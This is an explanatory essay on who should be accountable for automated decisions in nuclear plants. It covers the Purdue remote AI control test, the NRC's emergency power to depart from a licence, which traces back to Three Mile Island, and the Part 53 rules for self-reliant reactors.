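# Human accountability for automated decisions in nuclear plants and other safety-critical operations

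## What is automated in a nuclear plant, and what it means to be accountable

Nuclear power plants, airliners, chemical works and railways run under automatic control for much of the time, with people supervising. As automation has improved, engineers, regulators and operating companies have argued over which decisions should stay with a person. Many people hold that a person must make the decisions on which safety depends, for two reasons. The first is that a machine cannot be held accountable through a hearing, a fine or a dismissal. The second is that designers cannot foresee every situation a machine will meet, so someone must be able to judge the cases they did not plan for. Helmut Leopold of the Austrian Institute of Technology expressed the first reason in a foreword to Dudenhoeffer's *Past, Present, and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector* (2025), writing that AI may take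 on tasks, but people "must retain ultimate responsibility for what the machines do".

"Responsibility" can mean more than one thing. Suppose an electronic controller opens and closes a valve on a plant's cooling-water line. One night a sensor drifts, and the controller shuts the valve because of the false reading. A pump overheats, and hot water scalds a technician standing beside it. The controller was responsible in the sense that it caused the harm, as ice on a road causes a crash. The shift supervisor was responsible in a different sense, because looking after that part of the plant was her job that night, whether or not she did it well.

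Neither fact determines who deserves blame. People are morally responsible for what they did if they can fairly be blamed or praised for it, and philosophers usually require that they knew what was happening and had some control over it. An instrument technician who signed for a calibration but never did it would be morally responsible. But the sensor might instead have failed in a way that no test would have caught, even though everyone worked carefully. A case in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed is called a responsibility gap.

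Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to others and to face the consequences. The plant manager has that duty after the accident even with a clear conscience, because an inspector will want to know why the valve depended on a single sensor. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it, and it can exist without moral fault. Under most workers' compensation schemes, for example, the injured technician receives money without proving that the company did anything wrong.

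These distinctions narrow the claim about machines, because a company can be liable for what its controller does even if no person approved closing the valve. The need for somebody to pay therefore does not by itself require a human decision-maker. Accountability is the harder case because the manager can explain the decision to install the controller, which people made, but has much less to say about the decision to shut the valve on that particular night.

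### How a large reactor is run

In a reactor core, neutrons split uranium atoms, and each split releases heat and more neutrons. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them slows the reaction and withdrawing them speeds it up. A rapid shutdown, called a reactor trip, usually starts automatically. Several independent sets of sensors measure neutron level, pressure, temperature and coolant flow. When enough of them show a value past its limit (two out of four is a common rule), the protection system cuts the current to the magnets that hold the rods. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, the rods then drop into the core under their own weight within a few seconds.

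Fission nearly stops at that point, but the fuel keeps giving off heat because the fragments of the split atoms are still decaying. This heat starts at about 6 or 7 per cent of the full-power level, and pumps have to carry it away for days. The first pumps also start automatically, and most of the human judgement in an accident concerns the hours that follow.

During normal operation, simpler controllers hold pressures, water levels and turbine speed near their set values. Each compares a measurement with a target and corrects the difference using a formula that engineers fixed in advance. A large American reactor needs little more than this on most days, because its owner runs it at full power. In a February 2026 status table from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), 15 of the 18 units in one of its regions were at 100 per cent power.

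A crew of operators supervises this equipment. Each operator has passed a regulator's examination, and US rules generally prohibit anyone else from working the controls of a large reactor. The crew starts the reactor up, changes its power, takes equipment out of service for tests and, when needed, trips the reactor by hand. Written procedures specify the steps and their order for nearly all of this work. The plant's licence adds limits, such as how long the reactor may run while a safety pump is not working.

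A recent case in Florida gives an idea of how the work divides. In August 2026, three control rods dropped into the core of Unit 1 at the St. Lucie plant, and the crew shut the reactor down by hand. In WPTV's *'No cause for worry'*, Donald Wall, a professor of nuclear engineering, compared this to pulling over when a car's check-engine light comes on. The shutdown was easy to justify. Wall's harder question was what the event had in common with one in November 2024, when three rods dropped in the same unit during maintenance.

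The people on shift that day could hardly answer that question. The licensee, the organisation that holds a plant's licence and is answerable for its safety, is responsible for answering it. Here the licensee is Florida Power & Light, which was still investigating at the time of WPTV's report.

Regulators hold the licensee accountable even when a false reading has misled its staff. In 2020, a calibration error caused the instruments on a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana to show about a third of the true power. According to the Campus Alert Archive, a website that reconstructs campus safety notices from news coverage, the operators believed they were running at 4 kilowatts when the reactor was producing 12, its licensed limit, or more. The excess was far too small to damage the fuel, but the NRC issued a notice of violation to the university.

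### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in an automated system by their place in the control loop, the cycle of measuring, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a research example at Purdue's reactor, where a display lists recommended actions with their predicted consequences. Nothing happens until the operator picks one and applies it to a test rod.

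With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In a large plant, for example, a controller keeps the water level steady in a steam generator, the vessel where reactor heat boils water for the turbine. An operator monitors the level and can switch to manual control.

A person is out of the loop when nobody approves the system's action or could intervene before it takes effect. An automatic trip is the standard example, since the control rods are inserted before anyone could consider the decision. Few people object to this, partly because a trip can only shut the reaction down. Software that can raise power without anyone able to intervene does not have that limit. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is pursuing something close to this for small fast reactors, meant for places such as space or the sea floor, whose power may have to rise and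 fall quickly. According to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceNukes wins DARPA Fat Cat deal for Kilopower test*, the agency regards the rapid physical changes in such a reactor as "too complex for human operators to manage independently". In October 2026 it hired a company to build and test one on the ground, with the aim of fully autonomous control.

A single plant contains all of these arrangements at once, so whether it has a "human in the loop" depends on the function.

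### Where AI stands in late 2026

Nearly all the automation in a working plant is fixed logic, which means engineers wrote the rule and can say what it will do for any reading. Software that learns from data came later, and American power plants have so far used it mainly for paperwork and analysis. The most widely available example is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported that the software firm Atomic Canyon and several industry groups opened it to the whole US fleet in August 2026. A worker types a question and the software searches the plant's private servers for the answer. Plants tried it for six months first, including those of Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, told Axios that the purpose was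 to help workers do more and never to replace them.

Another use is sorting defect reports by type and urgency, since staff at a large plant write thousands of them a year. Theos and colleagues mention that Exelon, whose reactors now belong to Constellation, trained a language model on old incident reports to identify how equipment fails. Microsoft and NVIDIA sell a toolkit that drafts licensing documents and checks them for gaps.

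Some programs deal more directly with the reactor. One, described on Nuclear News' *ANS Winter Conference* page, forecasts thermal limits at boiling-water reactors, which cap how much heat the fuel may produce. The International Atomic Energy Agency gave the software's developers and two utilities an award for it in 2025. The software cannot move control rods, and a mistake in any of these programs can affect the plant only if a person trusts the output and acts on it.

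No US power reactor gives AI access to its controls. The country's two newest power reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024 with digital control systems, but those systems follow fixed logic. Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) overstates the contrast with Purdue's own reactor when it says that digital technology at other American reactors is mostly limited to sensors.

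Research is well ahead of practice. In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), a trained model adjusted reactor power in a simulator, and in 95 runs out of 100 its error was no more than about 1.3 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for a conventional controller. The comparison favours the model, because the conventional controller had to choose each rod movement in a single step, assuming that power changes linearly with rod position. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, is working with NVIDIA to prepare PROMETHEUS, which POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) describes as a first demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI.

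### The Purdue test

An experiment at Purdue is the closest an American reactor has publicly come to being controlled by AI. Idaho National Laboratory announced it on 13 July in *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, calls it the first time in the United States that engineers have adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time. The reactor, PUR-1, produces about as much power as ten microwave ovens use, while a large power reactor produces about 250,000 times as much heat as PUR-1.

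The team linked computers in Idaho, a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia and the reactor in Indiana. It started with an ordinary digital control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model, a program that learns by trial and error which actions score well. The software calculated movements for an auxiliary rod and sent them to Indiana. Nobody there moved a control rod by hand.

Theos and colleagues explain that the software could move only the auxiliary rod, which is separate from the reactor's three control rods and changes the reaction only slightly. The rod consists of indium foils in a sealed plastic container, which a small motor slides up and down in the reactor pool. It has its own controller, and the reactor's control system sends measurements out through a one-way link and receives no commands from the experiment. The protection system could therefore still have tripped the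 reactor whatever the software did.

Idaho National Laboratory gave no figure for the change in power and described only smoothing out small fluctuations and keeping the reactor steady. In normal running at PUR-1, according to Theos and colleagues, one rod corrects small drifts, another changes the power level, and the strongest moves only at start-up and shutdown. The software in the remote test did the first of these jobs, using a substitute rod. Theos and colleagues also followed the reactor through much larger swings, from zero to 10 per cent power, up to 65 per cent and back, but operators moved the rods in that trial and the computer model only predicted the result. Its predictions differed from measured power by 9.2 per cent on average.

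The announcement also does not name anyone who supervised the test. The laboratory stressed that the reactor's own safety controls took precedence, but that describes the equipment, not human supervision. Qualified people worked on a related project in semi-autonomous control. Slides by Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, list two senior operators and one operator on the Purdue team. In that project, the software forecasts the result of each possible action, scores it and rules out any that would break a safety limit. Who was watching during the July test, and what power they had to stop it, would matter a good deal if a larger reactor copied the arrangement.

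The research aims to copy it. Chatzidakis told Purdue University that staff in one control room might monitor several small reactors hundreds or thousands of miles away, and so cut the cost of running them. Demand for electricity adds to the pressure. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a critical report, estimates that AI companies want between five and fifty gigawatts of extra nuclear power by 2028, while nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years.

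### ADANES

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a more ambitious plan to build AI into ADANES, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, from design to maintenance. ADANES is a reactor concept that predates the AI plan, although *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) treats it as an AI system. The core of an accelerator-driven reactor cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. A particle accelerator supplies the missing neutrons, so fission dies away when the beam stops.

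The AI design has five layers: shared data, models of the reactor's physics, control of the physical equipment, coordination among software agents, and continuous updating. The control layer would go further than any use of AI at an American power plant, and continuous updating means that the software in charge next year might differ from the version inspectors examined. However, Zaremba's account relies on a report in the newspaper China Daily and describes a plan and a platform for testing it. The account includes no example of a reactor running under the system and does not specify which actions a person would have to approve.

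People disagree about proposals of this kind for reasons that predate AI. One view is that a qualified person must hold decision authority, the recognised power to order, refuse or stop an action, because only a person can answer for the outcome and cope with what the designers missed. Many designers of new reactors would rather build a plant that stays safe whatever its staff do or fail to do. A third view, which draws on the history of accidents, is that the person in the loop often takes the blame for a system they never really controlled.

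## The view that a qualified person must hold the decision

The two usual reasons for keeping a qualified person in charge are accountability and the limits of foresight. Each is easy to dispute on its own, so the strongest case for the view combines them.

1. Some decisions in a safety-critical operation put other people at risk, and somebody must be able to explain each of those decisions and face the consequences.
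2. Software cannot bear that duty.
3. Designers can make many of the decisions in advance, by building them into equipment and procedures, and they and the licensee can then answer for the results.
4. Designers cannot list every failure, so some emergencies will call for a decision that nobody made in advance.
5. Somebody must make that decision on the spot, and by steps 1 and 2 it has to be a person, with enough knowledge to judge the case and enough authority to act.

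Without step 4, a licensee could meet its duty to explain with nobody in the control room. The automatic reactor trip already works this way. Engineers chose the pressure at which the rods drop, analysts checked it, and the licensee and the regulator accepted it. If the reactor trips unnecessarily, those people can explain why they chose that limit. Accountability alone therefore requires a person who can answer for what the machine does, but that person may have done their work years earlier and elsewhere.

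Without steps 1 and 2, the argument shows only that something must handle unexpected failures. Thick walls and a large tank of water can handle many of them. A program trained on millions of simulated accidents might handle more. If it did better than a tired night crew, the impossibility of listing every failure would be a reason to give the program control.

The two reasons are stronger together because the emergencies that designers did not foresee are also the ones in which they cannot explain the program's choice. They can tell an inquiry only that they never considered the case. A licensee that had left the choice to a program could explain no more than the manager of the plant with the faulty cooling-water valve, who could say only why the controller was there. A shift supervisor who made the choice can describe what she saw, which alternatives she considered and why she rejected them.

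Step 5 is the easiest to challenge. Licensees already answer for their operators' judgements, including ones they did not foresee, and a company could accept the same duty for a program. Defenders of the view can reply that a company can account for an operator's judgement only because it can question the operator. That reply would be much weaker if the software produced a faithful account of its own reasons.

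### The IBM slide

The accountability half of the argument has a well-known slogan, from a page that IBM supposedly used in staff training in 1979: "A computer can never be held accountable", followed by "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) collected what little is known of its origin in *A computer can never be held accountable*. Jonty Wareing, who had looked into it, told him that somebody found the page among their father's work papers and that a flood later destroyed it. Wareing also wrote to IBM's archives, which could not find a copy, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Willison believes the image first appeared online in a tweet in February 2017.

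There is no original to examine, so the only evidence for the date is a photograph and the word of the person who posted it. An article on IBM's website in January 2025 credited the line to a 1979 training manual, but that adds little if the company's archivists cannot find the manual. The page is poor evidence of what IBM's policy was, though it may well be genuine.

The reasoning on the page does not depend on who wrote it, but it has a gap. Its "therefore" follows only if whoever makes a management decision must also answer for it, and the automatic trip shows that the one who decides and the one who answers can be different. The argument also covers only management decisions, such as whether to keep a reactor running while a safety pump is out of service. Closing a valve at a set pressure is not a management decision in any ordinary sense.

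A contributor to a discussion on Andy Masley's blog rejects the slogan, arguing that people hold each other accountable in order to change bad behaviour, and that because training changes a model's behaviour, AI systems can be accountable in the only sense worth caring about. The objection is strongest for recurring mistakes, since engineers can retrain a program that keeps misjudging a water level. It is weaker for an emergency that happens once, because training may carry over to a situation nobody imagined, but this can't be checked in advance. The objection also leaves out the duty to explain, which people living near a damaged plant would still expect somebody to fulfil.

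### Why nobody can complete the list

Some of the difficulty in step 4 would remain even if the engineers were as careful as possible and had more money and time.

Part of it comes from specifications, the documents that set out what a system should do in each situation. Engineers test a program against its specification, so if the specification is wrong, a program that follows it perfectly will do the wrong thing and pass every test. The controller that shut the cooling-water valve in the earlier example might have had a specification that covered a dead sensor but not a drifting one.

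Redundancy, the usual protection against failure, does not help much with mistakes of this kind. Under the common two-out-of-four rule, a protection system fails to trip the reactor only if at least three of its four channels (sets of sensors and their electronics) fail together. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, independently of the others, the chance that three or more fail on the same demand is about 4 × (1/1,000)³, or four in a billion. But if all four run the same program, and it contains a fault that shows up once in 100,000 demands, they all make the same error at once, and the system fails about 2,500 times as often as the first calculation suggested. A fifth channel running the same program would not help. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight in 1996 after its main and backup guidance units, which ran the same software, failed in the same way within a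 fraction of a second of each other. Engineers can have separate teams write different programs for different channels, but teams that work from the same specification will repeat its mistakes.

Software that learns from data adds a further problem, because no engineer wrote the rule it follows. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study prepared for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes such systems as opaque and the methods for validating them as still under development. One of its illustrations shows a program that is right on two tested inputs but wrong on an untested one between them. Testers can add more cases, but they cannot try every combination of readings that a plant might produce. The study also warns that a program that keeps learning in service may become unsafe after passing its tests.

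A risk model covers only the accident sequences that its analysts thought of. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and multiply by the chance that each safeguard then fails. In an invented example, a plant loses its outside power supply once in 20 years, its emergency generators all fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, and the crew fails to restore power in time once in 10. That sequence would damage the reactor about once in 200,000 years. The analysts repeat this for every sequence on the list and add up the results, so an omitted sequence adds nothing to the total, whatever its real frequency. If a single flood could cut the power line and disable the generators, multiplying the separate chances would give far too low a figure, and analysts could not detect the error from the calculation alone.

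When the NRC consulted on its new rules for advanced reactors, a member of the public asked how anyone could judge the right amount of backup when risk models leave out scenarios. The agency answered that it would judge each design's layers of protection case by case. It did not dispute that the models leave out scenarios.

People also leave things off the list deliberately. Designers choose a set of accidents, called design basis events, that the plant's safety equipment must be able to handle, and they treat rarer ones less stringently. In July 2026 the NRC proposed defining the term to focus on "credible, realistic risks", according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026). That may be a sensible use of money, but people judge what is credible partly by what they can imagine. If an event they dismissed happens, the crew on shift will have to deal with it.

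### A forbidden action at Three Mile Island

The NRC used the March 1979 partial meltdown at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania as an example when it changed its rules. Samuel Chilk attached the proposed change and the reasons for it to *Staff Requirements* (1982), a memorandum recording the commissioners' decisions.

The example concerns the accumulators, which are tanks of water under compressed nitrogen. If reactor pressure falls below tank pressure, the nitrogen pushes the water into the reactor without a pump. This is valuable when a large pipe breaks and the core needs water within seconds. The technical specifications, the part of a plant's licence that sets detailed operating limits, therefore prohibited the crew from shutting the tanks off from the reactor.

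During the accident, the crew needed to isolate the accumulators while the reactor was still at substantial pressure. Once the water has left an accumulator tank, the nitrogen in it can follow the water into the reactor. Unlike steam, nitrogen does not condense, so it can collect at high points in the pipework and obstruct the flow of cooling water. Nobody had foreseen this need when the plant got its licence, and NRC rules at the time allowed no departure from a licence under any circumstances.

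The equipment and the rule had both worked as intended, but their designers had a different accident in mind. If software had enforced the technical specifications by locking the valves open, it would have reliably taken the wrong action, and more testing against the specification would not have exposed the mistake.

Chilk's attachment gives other ways a sound rule can become a bad one. Several pieces of equipment may fail at once, causing two emergency procedures to conflict. An accident may unfold differently from how the procedure's writers expected. A routine test may fall due during an emergency, when it would distract the crew or take a needed pump out of use.

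### The power to depart from the licence

The NRC adopted the clearest legal form of the two-part argument in 1983 as its remedy, in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 50.54(x) and (y). Paragraph (x) lets a licensee take reasonable action that breaks a licence condition or a technical specification in an emergency, if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would protect people equally well is immediately apparent. Paragraph (y) requires prior approval from at least a senior operator, who holds the higher of the two grades of operator licence.

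After Three Mile Island, an NRC review group recommended that the most senior NRC staff available should also agree to any departure from the licence. The commissioners rejected this, and Chilk's memorandum gives their reasons. Requiring agreement would amount to amending the licence irregularly when there was no time for an amendment. It would also tend to shift the burden of safety from the licensee to the NRC, and the NRC employee on site might not be qualified to judge. The commissioners wanted the licensee both to make the decision and to answer for it.

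The licensee accounts for its decision afterwards. It has to telephone the NRC, before acting if time permits and otherwise as soon as possible, and the agency may ask for a written statement. The commissioners accepted that they might disagree with some of these decisions in hindsight, and said they would not penalise a licensee unless its action was unreasonable in the circumstances. They also admitted that the proposal gave little guidance on which situations would qualify, and asked for comments. They probably could not have given much more, since the rule was needed precisely because not every emergency can be foreseen.

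The person at the plant has this power only when nobody else could make the decision soon enough. When there is time, the licensee can ask for an amendment. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes a separate procedure for an unexpected breach that is not an emergency, such as one that would force a shutdown with no benefit to safety. Under that procedure, the regulator decides whether to enforce the condition.

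It is not entirely clear how well qualified that person must be. Victor Gilinsky, one of the commissioners, tied the authority to knowledge. He argued in 1982 for a senior operator because, as he understood it, ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the basis and importance of the technical specifications. But paragraph (y) sets a minimum rank, and NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explains that the decision passes to more senior managers if they are available. Those managers need neither an operator's licence nor a senior operator's agreement. NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* (2008) lists the final version of the clarification under 29 October 2008. The industry's trade body had published a template for security plans that called for both the emergency director and a senior operator to approve, and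 the NRC replied that plants were free to do this but that its rule did not require it. So when rank and technical knowledge conflict, American law gives the decision to the more senior person. This fits the argument from accountability better than the argument from unforeseen failures, which calls for whoever understands the plant best.

The power to break the rules also creates a risk that crews will use it wrongly. Suppose one emergency in fifty calls for a departure, and crews with this power also make a harmful departure in one of the other forty-nine. If the harm from the second departure equals the good from the first, the power has no net benefit. The conditions in paragraph (x) are meant to keep mistaken departures rare, and the commissioners expected licensees to use the rule rarely.

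The NRC has since extended the power to plants where it is much harder to imagine a use for it. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, a continuously updated online text of the rules for new reactor types, has nearly the same wording but adds generally licensed reactor operators, a new class of operators who don't have to apply individually to the agency. In May 2026 the NRC proposed separate rules for microreactors. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* lists the entry conditions as no more than 10 tonnes of nuclear material and an accident dose at the site boundary of no more than 1 rem, roughly what a patient receives from an abdominal CT scan.

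At some of these plants, the NRC expects operators to have no role in the safety functions. It would still let them depart from the licence in an emergency, because the agency "cannot predict every possible scenario". The NRC reasons that this power is for situations outside the safety analysis, so an analysis that finds no role for operators cannot show that they will never need it. The rule was still a proposal in October 2026, when the NRC completed its first major reactor rule under the 2025 executive order on nuclear regulation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

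This is the purest form of step 4 of the argument, but it makes it harder to defend calling these operators "qualified". Under the proposal, the NRC would inspect their training programmes and approve the examination methods, but it would not approve the programmes in advance or administer the operators' first examinations. Lighter preparation is reasonable for people who have little to do in the accidents that designers have analysed. However, the departure power is for accidents that designers have not analysed, and in those these operators would have the same authority as a senior operator at a large plant.

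The NRC did not compare a person with a machine in either 1982 or 2026. In 1982 the alternatives were a person at the plant, a person from the NRC and an unbreakable rule. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC explained why somebody should be able to depart from the licence and assumed it would be an operator. The law therefore supports the claim that rules written in advance are not enough, but it offers much less evidence that a person would handle the exceptions better than software could.

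### Engineering knowledge for the unexpected

A person with the authority to depart from the procedures also needs to understand the plant well enough to know what to do next. The NRC's rules for new reactor types therefore require engineering expertise to be available to the operators on shift.

Large American plants have had something similar since Three Mile Island: a shift technical advisor, who helps the crew recognise and diagnose problems. During the consultation, one commenter argued that new designs had made the post unnecessary. The NRC partly accepted the premise. It expects the new reactors to need very few, if any, operator actions that matter to safety, and it had already agreed to drop the advisor for one small reactor design, NuScale's. But it kept a requirement for expertise and changed its purpose to supporting the operators in situations that neither their training nor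 their procedures cover.

The agency relied for this on an August 1989 policy statement on the education of senior operators and shift supervisors. The statement acknowledged that such situations could arise, and called for some people on each shift to have an "innate understanding of the systems-level performance of a nuclear power plant". "Innate" is an odd word here, since the statement then says that people acquire this understanding by taking a degree in a technical subject. The idea is that somebody who knows how heat, pressure and electrical systems behave can work out what to do about a fault that no procedure covers.

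The commenter also objected to the degree requirement, arguing that the training introduced after Three Mile Island was a better foundation for critical thinking in a nuclear plant. The NRC kept the requirement, citing the policy statement. It cited no evidence that crews with a graduate engineer handle novel faults better, so both positions on this point were opinions.

The requirement is also weaker than the policy it is based on. In 1989 the commissioners wanted this knowledge on every shift, but under the new rules the engineer does not have to be part of the shift or even at the site. For an engineer who is off site, the NRC defines response time as the time taken to answer a request for help. That may be enough for a fault that develops over a day, but the departure power is for action that cannot wait, and an operator using it might have to decide before the engineer has understood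 the problem.

### What a person need not approve

The argument concerns decisions that nobody made in advance, so it does not require a person to approve every action. Most actions in a plant were decided in advance. When a controller adjusts a valve to hold a water level, it carries out a decision that engineers made years earlier and can still explain. Asking an operator to confirm each adjustment would add no judgement, and delaying a reactor trip for confirmation could be dangerous.

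Under the US regulations published in the eCFR, a new type of reactor may use load following, which means changing its output automatically in response to outside signals, such as a rise in demand for electricity. The plant must be able to refuse a demand immediately if meeting it could endanger the plant. Either an operator, an automated control system or an automatic protection system with cautious limits is enough to meet this requirement. A reactor could therefore change its output repeatedly without anyone approving the changes.

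The NRC's rule for new reactor types requires that licensed operators be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are stationed, whether or not the plant depends on them for safety. The draft had expressly required an immediate manual shutdown capability only at plants that do not depend on their operators for safety. A commenter pointed out that operators at the other plants might work off site and have no such control, and the NRC agreed and extended the requirement to them.

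## The view that safety should not depend on a person's action

Many reactor designers prefer plants that stay safe without human action in an emergency, because a person may be tired, misled by an instrument or too slow. They want gravity, automatic equipment and the properties of the fuel to stop the reaction and remove the heat. People are still accountable for such a plant, but they take on that responsibility when they design, approve and license it, years before anything goes wrong.

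In a 1983 handbook for the NRC, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann estimated that the chance a control-room crew would still not have worked out what had happened after a single abnormal event was about 1 in 10 at ten minutes and 1 in 1,000 at thirty. These figures came largely from expert judgement, but designers in several countries are similarly cautious and assume no help from operators in the first half-hour of an accident.

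Crews can also undo what the equipment has done correctly. Three Mile Island is a leading example. Pumps started automatically to force water into the reactor, but the operators reduced the flow because a misleading water-level reading made them think the system was too full, and the core overheated. The same accident also gave the NRC its example of a rule worth breaking.

### Leaving the work to physics

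Some protection needs no equipment. When uranium fuel gets hotter, it absorbs more neutrons without splitting, so the reaction weakens. Engineers call this an inherent characteristic. Other protection is passive, meaning it relies on something like gravity instead of a pump. In the design used at Vogtle 3 and 4, water from a tank above the reactor building can run down over the steel containment vessel and cool it for 72 hours without any operator action.

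Small reactors make this easier because they have less heat to remove. A day after shutdown, decay heat is about 0.5 per cent of full power. A large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power would still produce 15 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. A 10-megawatt microreactor would produce 50 kilowatts, roughly the output of two household gas boilers. A suitably designed vessel can lose that much heat through its walls to the surrounding air.

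For plants of this kind, the NRC has Part 53, a rule that covers new reactor types of any size, and has proposed Part 57, which would cover microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks.

### Responsibility taken in advance

The case for a human decision-maker is that nobody can list every failure in advance, so some emergencies will need a decision on the spot. Designers of plants that stay safe without human action can accept the premise and reject the conclusion, because an unforeseen failure calls for a decision only if the plant will get worse without one. If a small reactor shuts down and cools itself no matter what has broken, nobody needs to act, even if its engineers did not foresee the failure.

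They can also argue that accountability works better this way. The engineers who chose the fuel, the managers who ordered the plant and the officials who licensed it had months to think and left records. Outsiders could question their reasons before an accident, while there was time to change the design. A shift supervisor with four minutes to decide can explain her decision only afterwards.

On this view, the licensee is still accountable for the plant when no person is involved in a decision. The NRC kept the legal basis for this when it drafted Part 57. It considered removing the smallest reactors from the licensing system but rejected the idea, so every such reactor would still have a licensee, as it explained in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026).

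### How much the designers have to foresee

Defenders of a human decision-maker can reply that the designers still have to predict what could stop the reactor from cooling, and that they can miss something. The strength of this reply depends on how the designers demonstrate that the plant is safe.

Part 53 relies heavily on risk models, which cover only the accidents that analysts thought of. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) explains that these models mostly supplement other analysis under the older rules, but are central to classifying safety equipment and planning for emergencies under Part 53. An accident that analysts missed could therefore distort several decisions.

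Another method is to calculate the worst release that the reactor could produce. In a hypothetical small reactor, a person at the site boundary would receive 50 rem if all the radioactive material that can become airborne escaped, but the fuel coating always holds back at least 99 per cent of it. The dose can then be no more than 50 × 0.01, or 0.5 rem, which is half the limit in the proposed Part 57. This maximum applies whether a flood, a broken pipe or something that nobody considered started the accident.

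This means the designers no longer have to foresee every sequence of events, but they still have to know every way the coating could fail. If air leaked into the hot core and damaged the coating so that 3 per cent of the material escaped, the dose would be 1.5 rem, above the limit.

The proposed Part 57 would let applicants choose between two versions of this calculation, according to National Law Review. The "maximum hypothetical accident" is a deliberately pessimistic bound. The "maximum credible accident" leaves out assumptions that the applicant can show to be physically unrealistic or too cautious. The second version may give a more accurate figure, but it again depends on a judgement about what is credible.

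The reply is therefore weak for a reactor that could not give anyone outside the site a serious dose, even if its designers had missed something. It is much stronger for a large reactor, whose decay heat will damage the fuel unless cooling continues. It is also strong in aviation, because a crew cannot put an aircraft in flight into a safe state and leave it alone.

### What Part 53 requires of the plant

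The NRC affirmed Part 53 on 25 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April, according to slides by the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association. Developers may use it instead of the older licensing rules. It divides plants into self-reliant mitigation facilities and interaction-dependent facilities, where operators help keep the plant safe.

Section 53.800 of the federal nuclear regulations sets five criteria for a self-reliant mitigation facility. Together they require that:

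- radiation doses stay within the limits in design basis accidents without credited human action;
- the plant also copes with the other accidents in its licensing analysis without such action;
- the design assigns no safety function to an operator;
- the protective equipment works through inherent characteristics or has engineered protection against human failures;
- the plant has adequate defence in depth, meaning successive layers of protection, without any important human action.

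The requirement about human failures means the plant must withstand wrong actions as well as failures to act. Operators should not be able to defeat the protection by cutting back the cooling, as the crew did at Three Mile Island.

One commenter read the draft requirement on defence in depth as excluding people from every layer, and called that excessive and probably impractical. The NRC agreed that this would go too far and reworded the criterion to avoid discouraging operators from adding protection of their own. A self-reliant plant may therefore benefit from its operators, as long as its safety case does not depend on them.

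Another commenter asked the NRC to let a plant count on human help after a set time, suggesting seven days in one place and 72 hours in another, and warned that few plants would qualify otherwise. The NRC refused, because the plant has to reach a defined end state with no credited human action, however long that takes. A design that stayed safe for 72 hours but then needed someone to refill a tank before it reached that state would not qualify, because it would still depend on an operator.

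### The operators who remain

A self-reliant plant still has operators. They are generally licensed, which means the rule itself grants a licence to anyone who holds a qualifying job and has met the plant's training and examination requirements. They do not have to renew their licences or meet the medical standards for other reactor operators. The NRC approves the examination programme but does not review each examination before the plant gives it. It estimated that a plant would save about $2 million by using these operators.

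Part 53 still requires the NRC to approve the training programme and operators to pass periodic examinations to show that they have kept their knowledge. The plant sends the NRC their names every year, and the NRC can suspend an individual's licence. Operators must also meet fitness-for-duty requirements, which cover matters such as drugs and alcohol. They may still depart from the plant's licence in an emergency, and they still have the means to shut the reactor down immediately.

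One commenter wanted generally licensed operators to hold the same kind of licence and pass similar medical checks as other reactor operators. The NRC replied that generally licensed operators, unlike the others, have no role in safety functions. Another commenter suggested that the ordinary fitness-for-duty rules for plant staff would be enough, but the NRC insisted on additional rules because generally licensed operators handle the reactor's controls. The NRC therefore still wants to prevent these operators' mistakes, even though the plant must be able to tolerate them.

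Part of the reason for keeping a licensed operator is legal. The Atomic Energy Act defines an operator as anyone who manipulates the controls, and requires the NRC to set uniform conditions for licensing operators. When a commenter proposed that companies certify their own operators, the agency replied that the Act would not allow it. The continued licensing requirement at self-reliant plants is therefore weak evidence that they need an operator to be safe.

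The role may also change so much that its title means little. One commenter imagined someone without a licence telling the reactor which operating mode to enter, much as a householder sets a boiler. The NRC said this might be permissible if the person did not operate anything that counts as a control and a licensed operator was monitoring the plant whenever an action could affect the reaction. The licensed operator would then be monitoring the plant while someone else decided what it should do.

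The NRC also agreed that one operator may hold a licence for reactors in different places if the same company runs them and employs the operator. It would not license people to operate a design wherever it is installed, because companies may train staff differently and write different procedures for the same design. The condition keeps a single organisation answerable for the operator's work. It does not cover what the operator should do if two distant reactors need attention at once.

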